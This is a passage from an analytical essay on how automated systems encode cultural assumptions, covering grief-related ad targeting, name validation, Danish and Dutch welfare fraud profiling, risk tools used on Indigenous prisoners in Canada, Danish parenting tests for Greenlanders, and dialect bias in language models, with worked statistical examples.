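Brockell wanted companies to detect a loss automatically so that grieving people wouldn't have to search through menus. The objection is that this would require more surveillance. To notice all the signs she listed, a company would have to connect her searches, gaps in her activity, what she wrote and her friends' replies, and then infer that her baby had died.

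That inference could be dangerous if it reached the wrong people. In 2022, police in Nebraska obtained a mother and daughter's Facebook messages for a criminal case about an illegal abortion, and investigators could also be interested in a stored note that a pregnancy had ended. A company that can identify grieving people can also sell to them, such as by offering fertility treatment to women who have just miscarried. In the ICO's poll, 59 per cent of women named transparency about the use of their data as a concern when choosing an app, slightly more than the 55 per cent who named cost or ease of use.

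Brockell would reply that the companies were already watching her. This is a strong argument against a company that uses searches to sell prams and then cites privacy to justify ignoring a stillbirth. But it is an equally good argument for using less data. The company could show pregnancy advertisements only to women who ask for them, and when someone clicks "not relevant", it could stop all advertisements on that subject rather than guess what happened. This would have given Brockell some relief without anyone recording her son's death.

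Limited detection may be reasonable when signs of a loss are already attached to the post. One reader of Meyer's article suggested leaving out any picture if at least a tenth of the comments on it included words such as "sorry" or "condolences". This filter would be easy to run, but it would miss a happy photograph posted before the death. Companies should respond to a suspected loss only by withholding content. If the suspicion is wrong, a healthy pregnant woman misses a few advertisements, whereas a mistaken message of sympathy could terrify her.

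### Different ways of mourning

Some mourners want to see pictures of the person who died. Another of Meyer's readers had lost her mother in February, but Facebook's album began in April or May, and she could not add the earlier months. She felt that the company had erased her loss. A third reader's album began and ended with pictures of a father who had died that year. The reader found the pictures painful but shared the album because it was true.

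Other people seek much closer contact with the dead. *Remember You* (2026) studied users of "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died, and found that the chatbots gave them a private outlet for grief that other people didn't recognise. *Afterglow* (2026), which discusses how culture shapes online mourning, notes that mourners on the Chinese social network Weibo address dead strangers as well as one another.

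Customs differ just as much offline. Mexican families display photographs of dead relatives on altars for the Day of the Dead. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name and image of someone who has died, sometimes for years. Facebook would frustrate the Mexican families if it always hid pictures of the dead, and could offend people in these communities if it always showed them.

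Letting each user choose avoids imposing one rule on everyone, but the options can still reflect one culture's habits. Many Jewish families mark the anniversary of a death by the Hebrew calendar, so its civil date changes each year. A setting that mutes 14 June every year would miss it in most years. Muting someone who has died in one user's feed also does little for a community that expects everyone to stop showing that person's picture.

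## Household and name categories that treat some ways of living as suspect

A reminder setting that follows only the civil calendar is a small nuisance to a Jewish family in mourning, but similar assumptions do much more harm in software used to decide whom to investigate or turn away.

Designers have to decide what counts as a household, an address, a relationship or a name, and they tend to rely on the kinds they know. They build these into the fields of a form, or train a model on records in which these are the most common. The software then treats large differences from these as signs of error or dishonesty, and the person faces an investigation or a refusal.

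### Names that systems reject

Names are the simplest example, because a system can reject one without any statistics. Facebook required people to use the name they went by in everyday life, and it locked accounts whose names looked false. In October 2014 it locked out Shane Creepingbear, a member of the Kiowa Tribe. Early the next year Dana Lone Hill, who is Lakota, described having to send several documents to recover her account. When Lance Brown Eyes sent proof of his name, Facebook changed his name to "Lance Brown".

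The rule had a reasonable purpose, since people use fake accounts to harass others. But a reviewer who expects English surnames will take "Creepingbear" for a joke, and the user then has to prove that it isn't. This demand was especially demeaning to Native Americans, because government officials and boarding schools had replaced many of their grandparents' names with English ones. Facebook kept the rule, but in December 2015 it began to ask people who reported a name for more explanation and to let account holders mention special circumstances, such as belonging to an ethnic minority.

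Other systems require both a first name and a surname. Many people in Indonesia, Afghanistan and southern India have only one name, so they can't complete the form. American visas replace the missing name with "FNU", for "first name unknown", which can then appear on the holder's other documents as if it were a name. In November 2022 the United Arab Emirates barred visitors whose passports showed a single name.

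Spelling causes trouble when software compares records. Arabic names have no single spelling in the Latin alphabet, so one man may be Mohammed on his passport and Muhamad on his tenancy agreement. Suppose that each of five offices has a probability *q* of spelling a name differently from the passport. If the offices err independently, the chance of at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

This is 5 per cent for a familiar name with *q* = 0.01 and 41 per cent for a name with *q* = 0.10, although both people have been equally honest.

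The US state of Georgia required voter registrations to match other government records exactly, so a missing hyphen could delay one. In October 2018 the Associated Press reported that about 53,000 registrations were pending, nearly 70 per cent of them from Black applicants, in a state that was about a third Black. The state replied that these people could still vote if they showed identification. This reduced the harm, but applicants still had to resolve discrepancies that a clerk might have created.

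### A worked example with households

Household rules work less openly, because software usually puts a family on a list for investigation rather than refusing it outright. In this invented example, an agency flags every household in which three generations live together. A tenth of the agency's 100,000 households belong to a community where 30 per cent live this way, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. The fraud rate is 2 per cent everywhere.

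| | Community | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 3,000 | 2,700 | 5,700 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 60 | 54 | 114 |
| Flagged and innocent | 2,940 | 2,646 | 5,586 |
| Chance that an innocent household is flagged | 30% | 3% | 5.7% |

The community makes up 10 per cent of households but 53 per cent of the flags (3,000 / 5,700). Of all the flagged households, 98 per cent are innocent. The agency would expect to find the same number of frauds, 114, if it picked 5,700 households at random.

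The agency's own records will not show this. After the investigations, they list 60 cases of fraud among the community's 10,000 households and 54 among the other 90,000, so fraud seems to be ten times as common in the community. A manager who trusts those records will want more checks there, and a model trained on them will rate the community's households as higher risk.

### The Danish fraud models

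Denmark's "Really Single" model uses more information than this invented flag, and nearly half of the cases opened in 2023 involved fraud or error, which must be far above the rate among all claimants. But that overall rate doesn't show how much the household inputs contributed, or whether they work as well for a Pakistani family as for a Danish one.

Officials told Amnesty International that they look for cases such as 20 adults registered in a two-room flat. This is sensible to check, since some of them may not live there, but the same inputs also pick up extended families and people who share because they can't afford their own home. Copenhagen's control unit told Amnesty that its staff also treat a large household as a sign of fraud when they investigate the cases they receive, so their review may only repeat the software's assessment.

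The agency uses a second model, "Model Abroad", to find people who may have moved away and kept their Danish benefits. It scores the strength of each person's ties to other countries, using information such as citizenship, travel and property abroad. The agency then concentrates on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, where it has fewer arrangements for checking. The model defines "medium" and "strong" by comparison with other claimants, so neither term has a fixed meaning.

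One official defended the use of citizenship by saying that retired foreigners have more reason to leave, because they have family to go home to. The official conceded that foreigners and Danes would be treated differently, but described this as "a slight unfairness towards Danes". The agency also told Amnesty that ties to Denmark count for more than ties abroad and that citizenship alone can only produce a weak tie. Amnesty replied that the discrimination remains whatever the weight. A small weight limits the damage, but it doesn't justify including citizenship in the model.

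Udbetaling Danmark (2024) responded two weeks after the report appeared. It accused Amnesty of relying on factual errors, denied using data on ethnicity or religion, and stressed that staff investigate every case before anyone loses a benefit. It said that its software for checking pensioners abroad first excludes 98 per cent of them, and that the agency ranks the remaining cases by *undringsværdighed*, roughly how much they make an official wonder. It reported opening 351 cases in 2023 and making 36 decisions, worth 9.2 million kroner.

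That is about one decision for every ten cases, though some decisions may belong to cases from the year before. The decisions averaged roughly 256,000 kroner each, so the agency can reasonably say that the check recovers a lot of money. Its figures don't include the burden of the investigations on the other pensioners. Ranking cases by how surprising they look also favours people whose lives resemble the officials' own.

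The agency does not appear to have scaled back its use of data since the report. According to KL, the association of Danish municipalities, the agency's data unit supplied 33 per cent of the 20,123 control cases that municipalities handled in 2025. Amnesty argued that the models amount to social scoring, which the European Union's AI Act bans. The agency rejects this, saying that its checks have a clear purpose and are proportionate.

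### Dutch students who lived near their parents

Researchers have much better evidence about a Dutch system, because they eventually obtained data on the origins of the people it selected. Students in the Netherlands can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, even if they live with relatives or friends. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 the education agency, DUO, gave each recipient a risk score based on three facts. Younger students scored higher, as did those on vocational courses and those whose address was close to their parents'.

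Staff then worked down the list and chose whom to visit. Their reasons for a visit included too many residents for the floor area and registration with relatives. They left out students in student houses. A student who lodged with an aunt two streets from her parents therefore gave DUO several reasons to visit, though she was as entitled to the grant as a student who rented a room in a shared house. The rules rested on the assumption that young people leave home by moving in with other students.

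In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were defending against DUO had a migration background. The figure appears in a report by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Lawyers' clients aren't a representative sample, but DUO could not say whether the pattern was real. That year the minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had no data on students' migration background.

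The national statistics office later supplied group figures, which Algorithm Audit analysed in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The main results come from 248,650 grant recipients in 2014. Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European migration background were

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high risk score;
- 6.2 times as likely to be chosen by staff for a home visit;
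- 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

Most of the disparity arose after the formula had scored the students. Among students with a high score, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and thought the written instructions could have caused the disparity, but did not investigate how.

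The figures for visits and for unfounded visits differ. If staff visited nearly everyone they chose, visits to students with a non-European background must have found misuse more often. This doesn't show that these students cheated more, because DUO had chosen the two groups differently and nobody could check whether inspectors judged them by the same standard. Algorithm Audit's random sample was also too small to compare the true rates.

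In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, the education minister reported that about 26,800 students had a home visit between 2012 and 2023. Inspectors found misuse in roughly a third of cases, so they visited about 18,000 students without finding any. The minister admitted that nobody had properly justified the criteria and that his ministry and DUO had failed to act on warnings between 2010 and 2022.

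In a Tweede Kamer debate, an MP named Ergin challenged the word "indirect", asking what was indirect about the discrimination when officials had discussed selecting for non-Dutch students in 2010. The final criteria never included nationality, but such a discussion would make it harder to call the result an accident. The technology site Computable reported that the data protection authority also found the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria.

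In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. It did not try to work out which of them had cheated, because DUO had gathered the evidence by selecting students unlawfully, using carelessly chosen criteria. The state therefore also lost its case against the students who had cheated.

### Why deleting ethnicity does not help

The Danish agency and DUO both pointed out that they did not use ethnicity. This answers a charge of direct discrimination, which Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* defines for software as using group membership as an input, to the group's disadvantage and in a morally bad way. A system can discriminate indirectly without that input if it applies the same rule to everyone but the rule uses something that correlates with the group and puts its members at a disadvantage.

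In the worked example, a randomly chosen household has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the community. Once the agency knows that three generations live there, the chance is 53 per cent. Suppose the agency also records whether adult children live near their parents, and that this is true of 40 per cent of the community and 10 per cent of everyone else. If the two habits are independent within each group, the odds that a household with both belongs to the community are

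(10 / 90) × (30 / 3) × (40 / 10) = 4.4,

or a chance of about 82 per cent. Two innocent-looking facts have largely restored the column that the agency deleted. DUO's distance criterion probably worked like this, because the adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live closer to them. The evidence for that covers parents over 55 in general rather than the parents of students, but Algorithm Audit confirmed that short distances correlated strongly with a non-European background among grant recipients.

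Deleting ethnicity data also makes bias harder to find. DUO could not confirm or refute the journalists' claim until another office supplied the missing information. That office released only totals for groups of more than ten people, so investigators can test for bias without putting anyone's origin in a caseworker's file.

An agency could add ethnicity to its model to account for different household sizes, but it would then be treating people differently by ethnicity. Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) warns in *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026) that removing one kind of bias can make another worse, so authorities need to understand which kinds they are accepting.

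### Whether a feature is fair if it predicts fraud

If three-generation households really do commit more fraud, an agency could argue that ignoring this would waste money and lead to more inspections of honest people. The Dutch minister made a similar point about the random checks that replaced DUO's risk scores in June 2023. He wrote that, compared with a risk profile that works, random checks find less misuse and disturb more students who have done nothing wrong. European law also leaves room for this argument, because a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

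Past investigations are the wrong evidence for this argument because they show where an agency has looked. In the worked example, equal rates of fraud produced records that differed by a factor of ten. The agency needs to investigate a random sample, large enough to contain a useful number of frauds. Amnesty found that a Danish model for detecting maternity-benefit fraud was trained on about 25 cases, all from 2016. That is far too few to establish what a typical fraudster looks like.

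DUO took random samples in 2014 and 2017, but nobody used them to test the three criteria properly until the scandal. Age and type of education turned out to predict misuse too poorly to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among college and university students. By 2019, distance therefore had no proven value for most recipients, who were on vocational courses because the grant had been withdrawn from new students in higher education.

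A feature can also predict fraud overall without predicting it in the community that receives most of the checks. In the worked example, suppose that the fraud rate among three-generation households is still the normal 2 per cent in the community but 6 per cent elsewhere. Checking the flagged households would then find 60 frauds in the community and 162 elsewhere, a total of 222 in 5,700 households. That is 3.9 per cent, nearly double the normal rate. An agency that tested only the total would call the feature a success, although more than half of the households it investigated were no more likely than their neighbours to commit fraud. The agency therefore has to test the feature separately in each group.

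Even a feature that works equally well in both groups may not be worth using. Suppose the fraud rate is 4 per cent among three-generation households in both groups and 2 per cent among all others. Checking flagged households now finds 228 frauds, compared with about 121 from the same number of random checks, so 107 fewer innocent households are investigated. But an innocent household in the community faces a 30 per cent chance of investigation, instead of about 6 per cent under random checks. That might be acceptable if an investigation is a short phone call, but not if it means months without a benefit.

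Thomsen supports this way of judging the matter, arguing that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad when and because it causes harm, not because some rate differs between groups. If equal rates were all that mattered, an agency could satisfy its critics by harassing more families from the majority, which would help nobody. On his account, accuracy is not a complete defence either, because using an accurate correlation can still do a great deal of harm to people who are already vulnerable. The account's weakness is that someone can find it insulting to have her ordinary home treated as evidence against her, even if the investigation does her no other harm.

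Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), a study of the DUO case, called for strict regulation of risk profiling. By June 2026 the organisation wanted governments to ban risk profiling and to stop using it in the meantime, according to *Amnesty International* (van Trigt, 2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials. A ban would have prevented the harm at DUO. It would also rule out a profile that had passed every test described here, and agencies that used random checks instead would visit more honest people.

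They could avoid some of those visits by looking for more direct evidence. Amnesty suggests tax residence as a simpler way to check whether a pensioner still lives in Denmark. The employment minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen, told parliament that the agency can already see in which municipality or region people use their health cards. Checking this is intrusive, and a healthy pensioner may not see a doctor for a year, but unlike her citizenship, health card use is evidence of where she lives.

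## Scores used on people for whom they were never checked

A household feature can predict fraud overall and still fail in the community that gets most of the checks. Psychological tests and risk scores can fail in the same way, and the failure is harder to notice because each score comes with a manual for interpreting it. The developers based that manual on research with particular people, so anyone who applies it to others assumes that any differences between the two groups don't affect the prediction. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment* explains this assumption in the case of Indigenous offenders.

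### When the same score means different things

Measurement invariance is the property that the same score means the same thing in different groups. For a test of a trait such as memory, it requires that two people with equally good memories have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group:

P(answer | trait, group A) = P(answer | trait, group B).

The vertical bar means "given". A test that asks people to recall words in their second language breaks this condition, because someone with an excellent memory can lose points for a limited vocabulary.

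Calibration compares a score with what happens later. If the manual says that a score means a 30 per cent risk of a new crime, then about 30 per cent of the people with that score should go on to commit one. For the score to mean the same in two groups, the outcome has to be equally likely in both:

P(outcome | score, group A) = P(outcome | score, group B).

In an invented example, 60 per cent of the people in group A who score 7 reoffend, but only 35 per cent of those in group B do. The developers studied only group A, so the manual gives the risk as 60 per cent. A prison system detains 1,000 people from each group who scored 7. The number it holds needlessly, because they would not have reoffended, is

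group A: 1,000 × (1 − 0.60) = 400

group B: 1,000 × (1 − 0.35) = 650.

Officials who trust the manual will think the number is 400 in both groups. If their policy is to detain only people who are more likely than not to reoffend, they should not be holding anyone in group B because of this score.

The same tool might still rank the members of group B correctly. Researchers call this ability discrimination, a technical term unrelated to prejudice. They often measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If everyone in group B scored three points more than equally risky people in group A, the AUC could be the same in both groups, but the risks given in the manual would be too high for everyone in group B. A good AUC is therefore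 not enough to justify detaining someone.

Detention also hides the tool's mistakes. People in prison cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble, so the 650 never appear in the records as errors. To find such errors, an agency has to test the score before relying on it, or follow people it released despite a high score.

Even then, the records may be misleading, as the fraud records were in the household example. *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* attributes higher rates of arrest and prosecution in some groups to ethnic and economic disadvantage. If the police catch a larger share of the offenders in group B, a tool can match the arrest records perfectly and still overstate that group's risk.

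### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began to complain that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was assessing Indigenous prisoners with tools that nobody had shown to work for them. The service closed his complaint five years later, saying it was reviewing the tools. When his case against the service went to trial in 2015, there was no evidence that it had completed its research on them.

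By then Ewert was challenging five tools. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised assesses whether someone is a psychopath, and the other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, because their developers had studied mostly non-Indigenous people. He could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate. The judge found that scores from some of the tools had counted in decisions about Ewert's security level, temporary absences and parole recommendations. But Ewert had waived every parole hearing for which he was eligible, so the case doesn't show that a score kept him in prison.

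In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its governing statute, which requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant only keeping accurate records, and the two dissenting judges agreed. The majority replied that a risk score is also information, and that officials value these scores because researchers can test them. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had already tested some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, which suggested that such research was possible.

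Ewert needed to show only that there was good reason to doubt the tools and that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check them. He did not have to prove them wrong. This is the reverse of Robodebt, in which the agency made a doubtful calculation and left the person affected to disprove it.

All nine judges rejected his claims under the Charter, the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights. To show that the service had restricted his liberty arbitrarily, he would have had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. His equality claim failed because there was no evidence that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. The lack of research, which had helped him under the statute, hurt him under the Charter. People who rely on a constitutional right may therefore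 need a study that the agency failed to do.

The Court declared that the service had broken the law but did not cancel any decision about Ewert. If the service wanted to keep the tools, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the result, it might then have to use them differently or stop using them.

### What the prison service did next

Six years later there was still no tool developed by or for Indigenous people, according to the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). The office, which acts as an ombudsman for federal prisoners, had asked for updates at least five times. It said the service had never publicly responded to the judgment.

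The service had, however, commissioned a review of existing research. *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024) combined 91 studies of 22 tools, with data on 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most tools predicted reoffending moderately well, but many predicted it less well for Indigenous people. The differences were greatest for tools based on static factors, which a prisoner can't change, such as age at first admission or number of earlier convictions.

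Two of the tools that Ewert had challenged, the psychopathy checklist and a scale for sexual offenders, were among the most accurate and had some of the smallest differences between groups. The weakest were two of the service's own intake tools, which he had not challenged. Ewert was therefore partly mistaken about which tools were worst, but the service had no grounds for confidence in the tools until someone did the research. Olver and colleagues caution that some of the studies were of limited quality and that members of their team had helped to create some of the tools reviewed.

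They also found that Indigenous people with stronger ties to their culture were less likely to reoffend. But the Office of the Correctional Investigator noted that none of the 22 tools included culturally specific factors. A man convicted in his youth would have that conviction counted against him for life, with no credit for years spent learning from an Elder.

A study summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* examined calibration as well as ranking. The researchers pooled five Canadian samples of men convicted of sexual crimes, all already classed as high-risk or in need of intensive treatment. The table gives ten-year results for two related tools, the first of which is a revised version of one that Ewert had challenged.

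| Tool | AUC for Indigenous men | AUC for White men | Predicted rates for Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 0.66 (375 men) | 0.72 (848 men) | Close to the actual rates |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 (101 men) | 0.72 (416 men) | Too high |

The researchers supported using Static-99R, but not Static-2002R, for Indigenous men. One of them, Hanson, helped create the original Static-99, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their conclusion about Static-2002R could change because it is based on only 101 Indigenous men.

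The Correctional Service of Canada answered its critics in its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025). Its own researchers, advised by a panel of outside academics, had tested the scale that helps to set each new prisoner's security level and found that it predicted outcomes for Indigenous men and women. The overview gives no figures for calibration, so readers can't tell from it whether a given score means the same risk in each group. The service was also developing guidance on prisoners' social history and setting up an Indigenous advisory circle. It had done more than the ombudsman had given it credit for, but progress has been slow on a complaint from 2000. In its *2024-25 Departmental Results Report*, the ombudsman's office was still concerned that prisons were placing Indigenous people at too high a security level.

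### Parenting tests in Denmark

Danish municipalities used a non-automated assessment of parenting competence, known as FKU, to help decide whether to take children into care. A psychologist carried it out, and it included maths problems and geography questions, according to the National Catholic Register's *Why Did Denmark Make Mothers Pass a Parenting Test*. The BBC's *Our babies were taken after 'biased' parenting test*, by Bettiza and Morris, reports critics' complaints that psychologists tested Greenlandic parents in Danish rather than Kalaallisut, the Greenlandic language, and that the results did not reliably predict how well someone would care for a child.

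These complaints concern measurement invariance. A geography question can at best reveal something about general knowledge or reasoning, and is already only weakly connected with parenting. A mother who grew up in Greenland may miss the answer because her school taught different things or because she misunderstood the Danish. The psychologist would then record a weakness that the mother might not have. The mistake would also be hard to discover, because once officials have taken a newborn, nobody can observe how the mother would have raised the child.

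After an appeal from the Institute for Human Rights, one municipality, Esbjerg, stopped using tests that psychologists had not adapted for Greenlanders (The Copenhagen Post, *Esbjerg stops "discriminatory" psychological tests in Greenlandic family cases*). The national government acted later. In November 2024, officials caused a public outcry by taking a baby from a Greenlandic mother hours after the birth. On 17 January 2025, the Danish and Greenlandic governments agreed to stop using the tests in child protection cases involving Greenlanders from 1 May (International IDEA, *Authorities revoke controversial "parenting competency" test used on Greenlanders*, 2025). Campaigners had called the tests discriminatory for years (Nilsson-Julien, *Denmark abandons controversial 'parenting competency' tests used on Greenlanders*, 2025).

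That August, the municipality of Høje-Taastrup nevertheless took a one-hour-old girl from Ivana Brønlund, an 18-year-old with a Greenlandic background who had also taken the test. The social affairs minister asked the municipality to explain its decision, according to *Danish authorities take one-hour-old infant despite law banning the tests*. An appeals board reversed the decision the next month. The government began reviewing earlier cases.

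The Danish tests show that any standard test can apply its designers' norms to people who don't share them, whether a psychologist or a computer scores it. Having a person in the room didn't solve the problem. Standard tests, like the Australian aged-care tool, deliberately limit the assessor's discretion, which also makes it harder for a thoughtful psychologist to disregard a bad question. If software gave the test, there might be no one to see the mother struggle with the language.

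Ending the tests doesn't guarantee better decisions. Leiden Law Blog's *Culture misunderstood, families separated* argues that the discrimination extends beyond one policy. A caseworker who mistakes a mother's reserve for coldness could still recommend removing her child, and the mother would have no score or manual to challenge.

### Labels that answer a different question

Developers can make a similar mistake with a model's training data if they check the labels for one purpose, such as describing a picture, and then use them for another, such as deciding whether someone has broken a rule.

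Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this matters. They invented a dress code, a school-meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited anything with at least one of three features. One such feature in the dress code was short shorts or a short skirt, according to Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

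The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each rule and had 20 online workers label each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the worker ticked any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

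The descriptive method produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should give the same answer. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. Workers' verdicts differed significantly between the two methods for 38 per cent of all meals and 63 per cent of the contentious ones.

Compounding errors may explain some of this, as in the aged-care tests, because three features give a worker three chances to tick one by mistake. But they can't explain all of it, because workers who knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Extra context doesn't fully explain it either, because a difference remained when the researchers told the descriptive group that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the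 benefit of the doubt when a mistake could do harm, so someone may call a skirt short but not think it short enough to send its wearer home.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and compared the models' outputs with people's direct judgments of whether the rules had been broken. In all four settings, models trained on descriptions were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Training on descriptions lowered accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, using the normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent from switching to a larger model, though results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

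In a further check, the team found the same tendency with a large existing collection of online comments. The Government of British Columbia found a related inconsistency when it evaluated its own risk tool for people under supervision. Some probation officers recorded a problem only if they thought it had contributed to the person's offending, while others recorded it whenever it was present. Two officers who agreed about a man's drinking could therefore give him different scores.

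All the workers in the experiment came from one online platform, the rules were invented, and nobody faced a real punishment, so the results don't show how much harsher a working system would be. The experiment also uses people's direct judgments as the correct answers. If moderators excuse abuse too readily, a model trained on descriptions might enforce the rule better than they do. But an organisation that wants stricter enforcement should choose it openly, rather than get it by accident because it used cheap labels.

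### When a group is too small to test

Agencies can object that they can't validate a tool separately for every group, because some groups are too small to provide enough data. This objection is weak when it comes from Canada's prison service, since Indigenous people make up about a third of its prisoners. It is much stronger for small groups such as Greenlandic parents in Denmark or Inuit women in Canadian prisons.

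Small samples can still reveal large errors. Suppose that an agency finds only 50 people in group B who scored 7, and 35 per cent of them reoffended. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50) = 0.13,

so the true rate is probably between 22 and 48 per cent. The agency can't say exactly what the score means, but it has strong evidence that the manual's 60 per cent is wrong. With 1,000 people the range would narrow to between 32 and 38 per cent.

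Pooling data from several places, as in the study of Static-99R, gives more precise results but requires researchers to treat different communities as one. First Nations, Métis and Inuit people have different histories, and a tool that works for them on average may not work for each group. Ewert warns about "the Assumption of Homogeneity" in the subtitle of *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, his chapter about the case.

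A compromise is to combine the group's own rate with the general one and give more weight to the group as its sample grows. One simple formula is

estimate = w × group rate + (1 − w) × general rate, where w = n / (n + k).

Here *n* is the number of people in the group's sample, and *k* reflects how similar the analyst expects the groups to be. With *k* = 50, a general rate of 60 per cent and a group rate of 35 per cent, the estimate is 47.5 per cent for a sample of 50 and 40 per cent for a sample of 200. This makes chance results less misleading, but it pulls the smallest groups most strongly towards the majority's rate, and assuming that rate applied to them may have been the original mistake.

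A local study can avoid that assumption. British Columbia assessed its tool's predictions for Indigenous people separately and found that they were good. Agencies usually hold the scores and conviction records already, so such a study doesn't have to be expensive, though outsiders should check the results. Some problems can be found without statistics. Twenty interviews in which Greenlandic parents explain how they understood each question could be enough to expose a bad one. The Yellowhead Institute also distinguishes risk factors that are unique to Indigenous people from universal ones that need to be measured differently. Statistical tests of an existing score can't identify relevant questions that were left out.

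The remaining option is not to use the tool, as Denmark decided for Greenlandic families. The best argument against this is that officials will then rely on their own judgment, which may be worse. In Canada, a 2022 audit found that prison staff were more likely to override the security scale to a higher level for Indigenous prisoners and less likely to override it to minimum security. These overrides left Indigenous prisoners under tighter control, whereas Australian assessors wanted an override so that they could help people. Dropping a score could also protect the public if the score underestimates risk, or expose people to avoidable crimes if it works.

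An agency could use an unvalidated score to decide whom to offer voluntary treatment, where a mistake means a lost place on a course, but refuse to use it to raise anyone's security level or delay their release. An agency with too little data to know what a score of 7 means for someone can't justify keeping that person in prison because of it.

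## Language models and moderation systems that misread other cultures

A language model will nearly always answer when an organisation asks it to assess a job applicant, judge a post or choose a present for somebody's host. But there is no record of whose idea of a capable applicant or a polite present the answer reflects, whereas a psychological test comes with a manual that records whom its developers studied.

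### How a model acquires its defaults

Language models are trained to predict the next word, so they learn which descriptions usually follow which kinds of speech. Much of their training text comes from the English-language internet, where some people appear rarely, or mainly as others portray them. African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Some of what looks like the dialect online is parody. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, mention "mock ebonics", in which people imitate the dialect to ridicule its speakers. A model trained on this parody learns the insulting portrayal of those speakers as well as the grammar.

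Human ratings add to the problem. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) compared how reward models treat texts in African American English and in mainstream English. The reward models often scored the dialect version lower, and they predicted human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately on dialect texts. This may help explain why the models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) could recognise the dialect but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English. Replying in mainstream English isn't always a fault, since a speaker may find it patronising when software imitates her dialect.

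Developers also filter the training text and train models to avoid offensive content, but they can only remove what they recognise as offensive. Hofmann and colleagues argue that these safeguards remove open racism because it is widely recognised. Commonly used sets of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally, so subtler prejudice remains.

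*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared texts with the same meaning in different dialects and found that disparities build up throughout a model's development and use. They begin with tokenization, which cuts text into pieces for the model to process. Developers may therefore be unable to fix the problem at any single stage.

A system's defaults affect its decisions most where the instructions leave something open. If an employer wants "a confident communicator", the model has to supply an idea of confidence. A rule against praising terrorists leaves the system to decide what counts as praise. If a user tells an agent (a model that can browse and buy things by itself) to send a nice present to a Chinese host, it might order a clock, a gift that many Chinese people associate with death.

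### The dialect experiment of 2024

Hofmann and colleagues studied what language models associate with a dialect when nobody mentions race. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used a second set of unmatched tweets, because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things.

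The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various next words. For a word *x*, the association with the dialect in the matched pairs is the average of

log [P(x | dialect text) / P(x | standard text)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the dialect text and 0.001 after the standard version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect.

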